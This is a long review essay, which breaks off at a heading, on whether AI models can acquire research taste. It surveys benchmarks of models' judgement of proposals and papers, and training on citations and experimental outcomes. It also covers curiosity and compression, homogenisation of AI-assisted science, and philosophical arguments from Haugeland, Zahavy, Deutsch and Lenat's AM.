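The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Zhong and colleagues tested cheaper or openly available models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Designers of causal studies can also draw on a well-known set of techniques, whereas engineers often have to invent an approach. Problems are broader than approaches, so people also match each other more easily on problems. Among the 2026 papers on machine learning systems, 28 per cent shared a problem with a similar paper and only 4 per cent shared an approach.

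### Predicting what researchers would prefer

A model that comes up with mediocre questions might still recognise a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with between six months' and four years' experience scored the proposals out of five. The final test has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores ranked the same proposal higher 77 per cent of the time.

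The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs; guessing would get about 50 per cent right. None of the other models did clearly better than chance, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which were among the strongest of the time on practical tasks. General ability was therefore not enough for this kind of judgement, though with 92 pairs each score could be off by ten percentage points either way.

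Fable 5 got only 48 per cent at low effort but did better with more thinking. It was the only model that improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time, so extra test-time compute does not reliably improve results across models.

Some of the errors had little to do with taste. Each proposal answered a prompt. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, but did much worse on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Graders were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Models similarly gave too much weight to the distance to the car wash.

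*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) took next steps that researchers had recommended in 19 recent machine learning papers and paired each with a plausible one from a similar paper. One team had trained an AI system to search medical papers. The team wanted to give the system more of a scientist's tools, such as following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve the system's decisions.

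Eight models, mostly from late 2025, judged each of the 80 pairs in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. They chose the alternative both times in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. Several models often favoured the same alternative, which in some cases was to scale the work up or make it more general.

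In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction 61.1 per cent of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so random answers would score 50 per cent. The models score from about 54 to 76 per cent if they get half a mark whenever their answer changes with the order. The people's score is within that range, although they answered only 23 of the pairs.

A simple rule, choosing the direction whose wording was closer to the description of the project, would have picked the authors' direction in 80 per cent of the pairs, more often than any model did. Researchers mostly plan to continue what they are doing, so a program could match their choices well by comparing texts, without assessing whether continuing was wise.

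### How far experts agree

All these tests need a way to decide which choice was better. TasteVal uses a score that a program can calculate, but nobody has such a score for research questions or for much other valuable work. Hall and Myers note that METR has begun to evaluate models on "fuzzier" tasks, such as rating critiques of philosophical arguments.

The early stages of TASTE show that expert opinion can be a weak standard for judging proposals. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in two separate pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

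| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion didn't help. Two people can persuade each other without moving closer to a third person's view. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for the 65 judgements that researchers felt sure of after a discussion. Among those, it was 83 per cent for the 18 pairs with a gap of at least two points. It reached 92 per cent only when Baig and colleagues compared proposals that answered different prompts.

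The 77 per cent therefore applies to easy cases. Choosing between two good projects is usually harder than spotting a two-point difference, and the test has no right answers for the harder pairs, so it can't score a model on them.

Recordings of the discussions helped explain the disagreements. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which a discussion can correct. More often the researchers expected different results, for example about how widely a technique would work (23 per cent), or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (21 per cent). Running the experiment could settle a dispute about results, but not one about how to weigh importance against practicality.

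The human graders in Hall and Myers's test, SnyderBench, did not consistently agree on the quality of questions. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question about politics is a meaningful idea at all, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. They find it hard to see how AI could outperform people when there is no agreed standard of quality.

That may be too pessimistic. Graders can prefer one source on average while hardly agreeing on individual pairs. If each grader independently chose Snyder's question 65 per cent of the time, two graders would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5 per cent, of the pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The average preference would still be real, and a model could still reverse it by asking better questions. In TASTE, too, researchers agreed no better than chance until Baig and colleagues excluded the judgements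 that the researchers were unsure of. Doing the same for political questions might reveal some agreement, but it would limit the test to comparisons that graders felt sure about.

Citations are the usual alternative to asking experts. TastyBench (December 2025) used them, and so did *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026). SciTaste-Bench has models score published papers in six subjects, from physics to finance, and compares their answers with an index. Citations make up 29.5 per cent of the index and the journal's standing 15.3 per cent. The number of authors and countries involved makes up another 10.1 per cent, so papers with a single author lose marks.

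Citations record what other scientists found useful, but they take years to accumulate and depend partly on who wrote the paper and where it appeared. More importantly, a score for a finished paper reflects how the work turned out, and a well-chosen problem can still lead to a dull result.

AI models would be quick and cheap judges of research questions, but they seem to be biased towards the kind that models write. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers and had models write their own questions from the same background reading. AI judges rated the models' questions as highly novel, and favoured them even more strongly when shown both kinds together. Human experts preferred the papers' questions and found many of the models' questions narrow or tied to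 a single source. The AI judges often missed these faults unless they had to score them separately. This is a good reason to be careful with rTaste's count of valuable experiments, which AI auditors produced.

### Open questions described as partly answered

Before starting on a question, a researcher needs to know whether someone has already answered it. Finding out should be easier than judging the question's value, since it is mainly a matter of fact. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from papers that a conference had just accepted as new work. The papers came out after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results.

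GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but it said so plainly only 8 per cent of the time when a researcher asked in the ordinary way. It usually described the question as open while suggesting that earlier work had largely answered it. All six leading models in the test had a gap of 30 to 90 percentage points between the two rates.

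One question was whether a model could use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol replied that others had substantially studied this and cited a paper on privacy decisions, but that paper covered different situations and used far more of each person's history. When asked separately, the same model judged the question unstudied, and after reading the full paper it agreed that the paper differed from the question in several key parts.

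The error goes mainly in one direction. When a question had been answered and the models had the relevant paper, they said so in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. A closely related paper seems to trigger the vagueness. Replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic cut vague answers from 61 to 33 per cent across the six models, although their yes-or-no judgements barely changed.

More capable models were better at recognising an open question when asked for a yes-or-no judgement, but their ordinary answers didn't improve as much, so the gap between the two was larger. Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers, and compared the results with a public index of general ability. Ability correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy of the yes-or-no judgements and at 0.81 with the size of the gap.

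Vague answers could steer people away from good questions. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise on whether to pursue each project. After a vague answer, 84 per cent recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work, compared with 23 per cent after a plain one. They almost never advised dropping the project. Nobody has shown how human researchers would react.

A question can also be open because nobody has had a reason to ask it, so recognising an open question is only a small part of choosing a problem. But in this case, at least, the models had judged correctly and did not say so plainly in their answers, which is easier to fix than poor judgement. Zyskind assembled new answers from Astra's yes-or-no verdicts and its separate checks of the papers it had cited. This raised the share of answers that plainly called the question open from 8 to 95 per cent,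 without further training.

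## What could teach a machine which questions matter

Verifiable rewards work for sums and computer programs, but no quick check exists for the choice of a research problem. A model that lacks the judgement to choose well could instead learn it from substitutes such as scientists' past choices, the approval of other scientists, the results of experiments, and built-in curiosity.

### Copying past choices

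Pre-training already supplies the first of these, since the training text includes many scientific papers, each of which starts from a question somebody chose. It is harder to learn from this text which questions were good. Scientists rarely write up projects they abandoned after a month, so the text contains few bad choices labelled as bad. Papers also tend to present their question as the obvious next step, whatever else the researchers considered. Developers could train only on the work of outstanding scientists, but that would show the model what those scientists chose and not why they rejected the alternatives.

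A superintelligent system would also have to choose questions better than the people it learned from, and training it to imitate them doesn't reward that. It might still choose better than any one of them by combining the taste of many specialists.

### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to train models on the approval of other scientists. They define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can expect to receive:

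I = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …

Here c₁ is the number of citations in the first year, c₂ the number in the second and so on, and E means the expected value.

Tong's team built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow field and about the same date, but one had at least eight fewer citations than the other and at most 70 per cent as many. The team then used reinforcement learning to train models called Scientific Judge. The model reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one case it correctly chose a new algorithm for training AI models over a method for generating training data, reasoning that algorithms stay useful for longer.

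The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test pairs. An answer counts only if the model picks the same paper when the order is reversed, so a model that tends to pick whichever paper comes first scores close to zero.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% |
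| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 82.7% |

Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy also rose steadily each time the training data was multiplied. This kind of judgement therefore improves with scale once there is a signal to train on, although going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added less than two points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without the special training, so close to the best trained model that a test of 1,000 pairs is too small to tell which is better. Judgement about papers could come with general ability, or GPT-5.4 could have memorised which papers became famous.

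Memorisation can't explain all of Scientific Judge's success. The trained Qwen3 model got 83.1 per cent right on papers from 2025, including ones published after its base model came out. It also got 88.5 per cent right when the target was reviewers' scores for conference submissions. A version trained only on computer science improved in mathematics and physics too. Training still helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the models weren't just picking out famous names.

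But an abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the test partly measures whether a model can recognise a good result. The test pairs were also fairly easy, because one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. Citations can also come too late to be useful. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas got little attention until 1900, so a model trained on citations from the 1870s would have learned to overlook work like his.

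Tong's team then used a small Scientific Judge to train another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers, Thinker wrote several follow-up ideas, Judge compared every pair of them, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. With eight ideas, for example, one that beat five of the other seven would get 5/7. Because the reward is relative, the best of eight dull ideas would get the maximum reward.

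A panel of three leading AI models chose the larger Thinker's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. Most of this gain probably didn't come from citations. When Tong and colleagues replaced Judge with the same small model before its citation training, the resulting Thinker still won 73.0 per cent of the time. Thinker beat GPT-5.2 in 61.0 per cent of comparisons and the Chinese model GLM-5 in 58.5 per cent, but won only 43.0 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. Those three competitors were also the judges, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. Since AI judges tend to give higher ratings to the kind of question that models write, these results are weak evidence that the ideas were worth pursuing.

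*TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) try to learn the taste of individual researchers instead. One person's preferences may be more consistent than a community's, but they could still be wrong.

### Predicting how experiments turn out

The result of an experiment is a more objective signal than a citation. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. Both methods in a pair had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and the task was to predict which one won on more of the paper's tests. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers. It ​picked the winner in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs.

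On 45 pairs about language technology, the system got 29 right (64.4 per cent) and the majority view of five experts got 22 right (48.9 per cent). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is uncertain. The system also got 21 of 33 unpublished pairs right, which is encouraging but could be luck.

Before this training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time, even with the search tool, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than guessing. Both had presumably seen thousands of papers that compare methods. Learning to predict the text of those papers had not made them good at predicting results, but training on 6,000 labelled examples made GPT-4.1 good at it. The starting model mattered too, since the same training raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect GPT-4.1 benefited from both better reasoning and more recent knowledge.

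*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger set of more than 2,600 experimental records, representing over 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Knowledge drawn from past experiments in the same setting made models clearly better at ranking new experiments, and could help more than switching to another model or increasing the reasoning effort. When models used their predictions to decide which experiments to run, this knowledge raised the best improvement they found by 15.8 per cent. Someone has to run experiments to get such records, though a believer in scaling can reasonably call them more data.

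In all of this work the goal is fixed in advance, so the signal can teach a model taste in experiments but little about which problems to choose. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to make such forecasts matched or beat leading ones, but acknowledges that its experiments don't yet show how much the forecasts would help in coming up with ideas.

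Rewarding a model when its experiments work could also teach it to propose experiments that are likely to work, which provide less information. If an experiment can only work or fail and has a 50 per cent chance of working, its result provides 1 bit of information. If the chance is 95 per cent, the result provides only about 0.29 bits on average. Developers could instead reward experiments whose results the model fails to predict, but that causes a different problem.

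### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent in a maze can be given a reward whenever its predictions turn out wrong. At first this leads it to explore, because each new corridor brings surprises. But if it comes to a television showing static, it can collect rewards for as long as it watches, because it can never predict the next pattern of dots. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. A scientist with the same fault might keep studying random events, such as coin tosses, that she could never learn to predict.

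The usual remedy is to reward progress instead of surprise. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, proposed measuring progress by compression, meaning how briefly the agent can store what it has observed:

reward = (bits needed before learning) − (bits needed after learning)

A screen of 1,000 random black and white dots takes 1,000 bits to store however long the agent studies it, so the reward is zero. A table of the distances that stones fell in known times might take 10,000 bits. If the agent discovers d = ½gt², it needs to store only the formula and the small errors, which might take 3,000 bits, so its reward is the 7,000 bits saved. After that, watching more stones brings almost no reward, so the agent has reason to look for something else. Schmidhuber suggests calling an unusually large saving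 a discovery.

Storing a token that a model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the model's loss on that token in different units. Compression progress is therefore a fall in loss on data the agent already has. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes interestingness as the steepness of the learning curve. In principle, the loss that pre-training reduces could also guide the choice of what to study next.

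However, the agent has to choose what to work on before it knows how much progress it will make. It has to forecast its own learning, and a hard problem can look like noise for years. The 2007 proposal favours regularities that are "quickly learnable", which would put a theory that takes eight years at a disadvantage. Compression also doesn't measure importance. An agent could make steady progress by learning the timetables of every bus company in the world, which a pure mathematician might accept as an occasional detour but a medical charity would not. The formula for the value of information includes the loss from each outcome, but compression progress has no such term.

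### When everyone follows the same signal

Even an accurate signal can do harm if everyone follows it. Suppose one approach to curing a disease has a 60 per cent chance of working and another, independent of it, has a 30 per cent chance. A laboratory that wants the best odds will take the first approach. If every laboratory does so, the chance of a cure is 60 per cent. If just one switches to the second, and one laboratory is enough to try an approach properly, the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72 per cent. A million copies of the same model, all ranking projects the same way, would make it more likely that every laboratory takes the same approach.

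AI models do give rather similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, of the kind people send to chatbots, 50 times. They scored similarity on a scale where unrelated answers get about 0.1 and identical ones get 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family produced the same one, word for word.

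*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. When the request was for a metaphor involving time, an answer that compared time to a river could score close to one that compared it to a thief. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But the original study didn't measure how varied people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Asking models to avoid the obvious reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent, but didn't clearly increase the number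 of different ideas.

Neither study looked at research questions, but Jiang and colleagues found that the scores of reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, matched human ratings less well where people disagreed with one another. They had collected 25 ratings for each of several hundred answers. Experts often disagree about new research questions, so a reward model may be a poor guide for training a machine to ask them.

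Science provides some evidence of narrowing. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

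Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured a sample's range by how widely its points spread. Papers that used AI had a 4.63 per cent narrower range than the others. The range was narrower in over 70 per cent of the more than 200 subfields studied. AI use was also associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. Hao's team thinks AI draws research towards topics with plenty of data.

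The difference is modest, at under 5 per cent, and is an association. Papers that use the same AI methods might also appear closer together simply because they share a vocabulary. Most of the AI in the study was older than today's language models, and people chose the questions. Still, the AI papers got nearly twice as many citations a year as the others while covering less ground, so rewarding citations in training might tend to favour them. Tong's team also had Scientific Thinker start every idea from a paper that was already popular.

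The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, which describes the same study, calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise" that extend what scientists can observe and test. A new telescope or sensor supplies data that nobody has analyzed yet. But a system tuned only to surprise would get stuck on the noisy television, so it would also need a way to tell which surprises it can learn from.

### Whether a machine would have to care

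The philosopher John Haugeland thought that a computer has no sense of self, so nothing that happens can enlarge or diminish it. Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* report his view as "computers don't give a damn". If he is right, a machine would have nothing at stake in the answer even with a perfect training signal.

Haugeland's criticism of AI was more about ability than Searle's was. In Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he said that he had tried to explain why early language programs failed, whereas Searle's objection would stand even if they had worked. One example in the lecture notes is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", where the reader has to realise that "it" means the raincoat, not the bathtub. Language models now handle such sentences easily, though they show no sign of caring about what the sentences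 describe. That counts against the idea that a system must have something at stake to understand ordinary language, but it might still need something at stake to choose research problems.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed a related objection in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes reckoning from judgement. For Smith, reckoning is the calculating kind of intelligence that computers excel at, and it includes modern machine learning. Judgement, according to the University of Toronto's summary of the book, is dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. If Smith is right, more computation would produce more reckoning but not judgement.

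The distinction matters somewhat for research. Suppose a scientist who wants to cure malaria uses citations to find promising work. After some years she notices that the most cited papers aren't leading to treatments, so she stops relying on citations because she cares about curing malaria, not about citation counts. A system trained only to raise citation counts would keep trying to raise them.

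But she also needed evidence that the score was misleading, and a machine could get such evidence by following how many patients recover or asking people what they want. A vet can tell what matters to a horse without wanting the same things, and a system might likewise track what matters to people without caring about it. McCarthy insisted in his draft review of Haugeland's book (1986) that the theory behind AI was only that intelligent behaviour can be realised computationally. Smith's standard may also be too high. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) calls his conception of judgement "highly idealized" and finds its implications for when to use AI less clear than he suggests. Many scientists choose problems to get a grant or a promotion, and some of them still choose good problems.

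This reply assumes that a question matters because it matters to someone. The formula for the value of information assumes the same, since its costs must fall on somebody. Tong's team takes a version of this view from David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They also cite Immanuel Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense that takes into account how others might judge. If importance is a verdict of this kind, a machine can learn to predict it. Citations are a crude measure of that verdict because anyone who publishes a paper can cite another, whereas Hume required his judges to be qualified.

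One could also argue that some questions are important whoever asks them. The fact that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum was relevant to the geometry of space long before anyone was interested in either. How much an answer would explain doesn't seem to depend on what people want, and compression progress is an attempt to measure something like it. But whether to spend the next million pounds on gravity or on malaria also depends on whose interests count and by how much.

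A machine may not need to care about a question to judge either part of its importance. It would have to estimate how much an answer would explain before anyone has that answer, and none of the signals tried so far directly rewards this. It would also need a target for comparing questions across fields, such as gravity and malaria, and the graders in SnyderBench and TASTE often disagreed even within one field. More computation could help a system find out what each person wants, but when people want different things, somebody still has to decide which to prioritize.

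## Whether machines can ask questions that need new concepts

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and suggests looking for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people don't need to search for what they already know and can't search for what they don't know, because they can't tell what to look for.

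Socrates responds by questioning a slave boy about geometry. A square has sides of two feet, so its area is four square feet, and the boy has to find the side of a square with twice the area. He tries four feet, which gives sixteen, and then three, which gives nine. Socrates leads him to the diagonal of the first square, which gives exactly eight. Plato thought the boy's soul had known this all along and only had to remember it. A simpler explanation is that the boy could test his guesses, because he knew from the question that the area had to be eight square feet, even though no fraction exactly equals the side's length, √8 feet.

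A question in familiar terms can lead to an unfamiliar concept. Einstein started from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, an oddity that can be described in the terms of Newton's physics. It led him to ask how matter curves space and time, a question that needed concepts Newton's physics lacked. Physicists had known about the equality for more than two centuries without thinking it needed an explanation. Some critics of scaling doubt that a system trained on what people have already written would notice that such a fact needs explaining.

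### Good students and good researchers

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, bases his doubts partly on his own career. He got excellent marks at school and could predict the exam questions, but when he began a PhD he found that he was a mediocre researcher, because he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book and struggled to challenge what he had learned. *The Einstein AI model* (Wolf, 2025) argues that AI companies are building the same kind of student. They test models on very hard questions with known answers and train them to be helpful, which he thinks will produce "yes-men on servers". According to Fortune (2025), he also pointed out that a language model looks for the most likely continuation, while people in science and art usually want the most interesting one.

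Wolf's best-known example is Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake. Wolf calls the move an excellent answer to a question that the rules of Go already defined, and says a breakthrough on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go.

A language model assigns probabilities to unlikely continuations as well as likely ones, so a user can ask for an unpopular hypothesis and often get one. This only partly answers Wolf, because most unpopular hypotheses are wrong and the model would still have to pick out the few worth pursuing. Wolf also slightly oversimplifies the history when he describes Copernicus as going against everything in his "training dataset", because Copernicus knew that the Greek astronomer Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre about 1,800 years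 earlier.

A program has invented a board game that people wanted to play. In 2007 Cameron Browne's Ludi combined and altered the rules of existing games, played each new game against itself, and scored it on qualities such as how long the outcome stayed uncertain. One of the results was Yavalath, which later went on sale. A player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. Yavalath is not as great a game as Go, and Browne had decided what makes a game good, but a machine can evidently invent rules if it has a way to score them.

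### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a more precise version of the argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Peirce explained this division with a bag of beans.

| Reasoning | What is known | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag | These beans are white |
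| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from this bag |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction might suggest that white beans on a table came from a nearby bag of white beans, when they actually came from somewhere else. Zahavy also uses "abduction" to mean inventing a new rule to explain a surprising fact. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack any mechanism for abduction.

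His case study is general relativity. He argues that induction could hardly have produced it because there was almost no prediction error to learn from. Experiments had confirmed that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly in Newton's theory was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that worked by reducing its errors would have had little error to remove by rebuilding physics, and adding a planet would have been much simpler than adding curved space. This is also an objection to Schmidhuber's idea that discovery is progress in compression, since Einstein spent years on complicated, incorrect equations before anything became simpler.

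Much of the later work was deduction. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, considered equations very close to the right ones but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. Correcting this took two more years. Although Zahavy thinks a current language model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might even catch the error, deduction can't supply the assumptions it starts from.

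The most important assumption came from a thought experiment. In 1907 Einstein imagined a man falling off a roof, who would feel no gravity as he fell. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When she lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, so she sees them fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are the same phenomenon, which explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy argues that this required simulating physical experience, which a system confined to text can't do. He suggests giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds where they could, for example, cut the cable of a lift and see what happens.

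Zahavy's history is a strong argument against expecting a theory like Einstein's to come from lower prediction error alone. The small networks he cites, which predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, support the same conclusion. But his evidence doesn't show that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to such a theory, as he claims. Einstein could work from a contradiction between special relativity and Newton's gravity, which acts instantly over any distance, and Zahavy allows that a model might find such contradictions in the literature.

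Zahavy also describes the original ARC-AGI grid puzzles as a test of abduction, because two to five examples are too few for statistics. The best models now solve nearly all of those puzzles, so by his account current systems can make some abductive leaps. His remaining claim, that doing physics requires a body or a simulated one, could be true, but one physicist's memories of how he thought can't establish it. Millions of people have understood the falling man from a written description. Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics something else would have to replace physical experience.

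### Deutsch's problems and conjectures

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, reaches a similar conclusion about current AI, but his argument doesn't rely on the body. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that anyone derives theories from observations, so on his view even Zahavy gives induction too much credit. For Deutsch, knowledge begins with a problem, by which he means a conflict between ideas. People guess at explanations that would resolve it, then criticise the guesses, and observations help to eliminate the bad ones. He thinks the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate anything a brain does, so a computer with the right program could do all of this. But he doubts that training a system to match existing data will produce that program.

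Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch at an event in Berlin in September 2025 what would change his mind. Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen this one. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

The condition about choosing the problem matters most, because without it a correct theory might show only that the model was very good at answering a question physicists had asked for a century. It is also the hardest to verify, because a model can write a convincing account of its motives even if it doesn't describe what produced its answer. People's memories of their own discoveries aren't very reliable either, but people usually leave letters and notebooks that can be used to check them.

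Something close to the first half of Altman's example has already happened. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 25 November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, which he had worked on for months with GPT-6 Astra. Even if the theory is right, Astra didn't have to discover that physics needed a quantum theory of gravity.

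### New ideas from old parts

A believer in scaling can reply that new concepts are mostly combinations of old ones. When Einstein needed mathematics for curved space, Bernhard Riemann had already created it in the 1850s, and Grossmann knew where to find it. Wolf's own example of CRISPR is similar. Biologists had known for years about a defence system in bacteria, and had long wanted to edit genes precisely, before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier connected the two. A model that has read nearly everything has more concepts to combine than any person.

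A system that knows more ideas also has more combinations to reject. A thousand ideas make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and nearly all of them are useless. Recombination explains where the parts of a new concept come from, but a system still needs some way to tell which combination to keep.

Simultaneous discoveries are better evidence for the optimists. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If two people have the same idea at about the same time, it probably doesn't depend on a unique mind, and a machine with the same background might have it too. General relativity partly fits this pattern. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström published rival theories of gravity in 1912 and 1913, and by November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was competing with Einstein to find the final equations. But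 Hilbert had learned of the problem from Einstein's lectures that summer. Of the several people asking how to reconcile gravity with special relativity, Einstein was the one who treated the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as the main clue.

The remaining problem is selection, which Ludi handled with a scoring formula. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to computer programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. Zahavy objects that such systems only optimise within a framework someone else has fixed. Half a century ago, Douglas Lenat tried to get round this limitation by writing a program that scored concepts for how interesting they were.

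### The Automated Mathematician

Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, or AM, at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and roughly 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and rating how interesting they were. It worked on whichever task had the highest rating, and nobody gave it theorems to prove.

The program AM had a rule for loosening any definition that hardly anything satisfied. It tested the definition of equal lists on random examples, found that they almost never matched, and dropped the requirement that the items be the same. Lists now counted as equal if they had the same length, which gave AM the counting numbers. From there it reached addition, multiplication and divisors. Another rule was to look at extreme cases, so AM examined numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.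 It then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture from 1742.

As Lenat's program AM moved further from sets, its rules applied less and its new concepts became steadily duller. Lenat first thought the problem was that AM could create concepts but not new rules for judging them, so his next program, Eurisko, could modify its rules as well. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown argued that much of AM's apparent judgement had come from Lisp, the computer language it was written in. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program. Lisp resembles mathematical notation, and a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics, but a small change to a long one usually produces nonsense.

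Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined Lenat's published account the same year and found it hard to tell how much the program had done by itself. Lenat could name AM's concepts and direct its attention, and he knew which concepts were important. Meno also asked how someone would recognise what they were looking for if they found it. AM found the primes, but Lenat recognised them as one of the most important ideas in mathematics.

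More computing time would have given AM more concepts without making it better at judging them. A modern language model is in a much better position because it has learned from an enormous amount of mathematics and can write new rules for itself. It may still stop producing interesting concepts if nothing outside it corrects its judgement of what is interesting. Developers have tried citations, ratings and experimental results as training signals, but these all depend on concepts that people already have.

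### Training a model on the past

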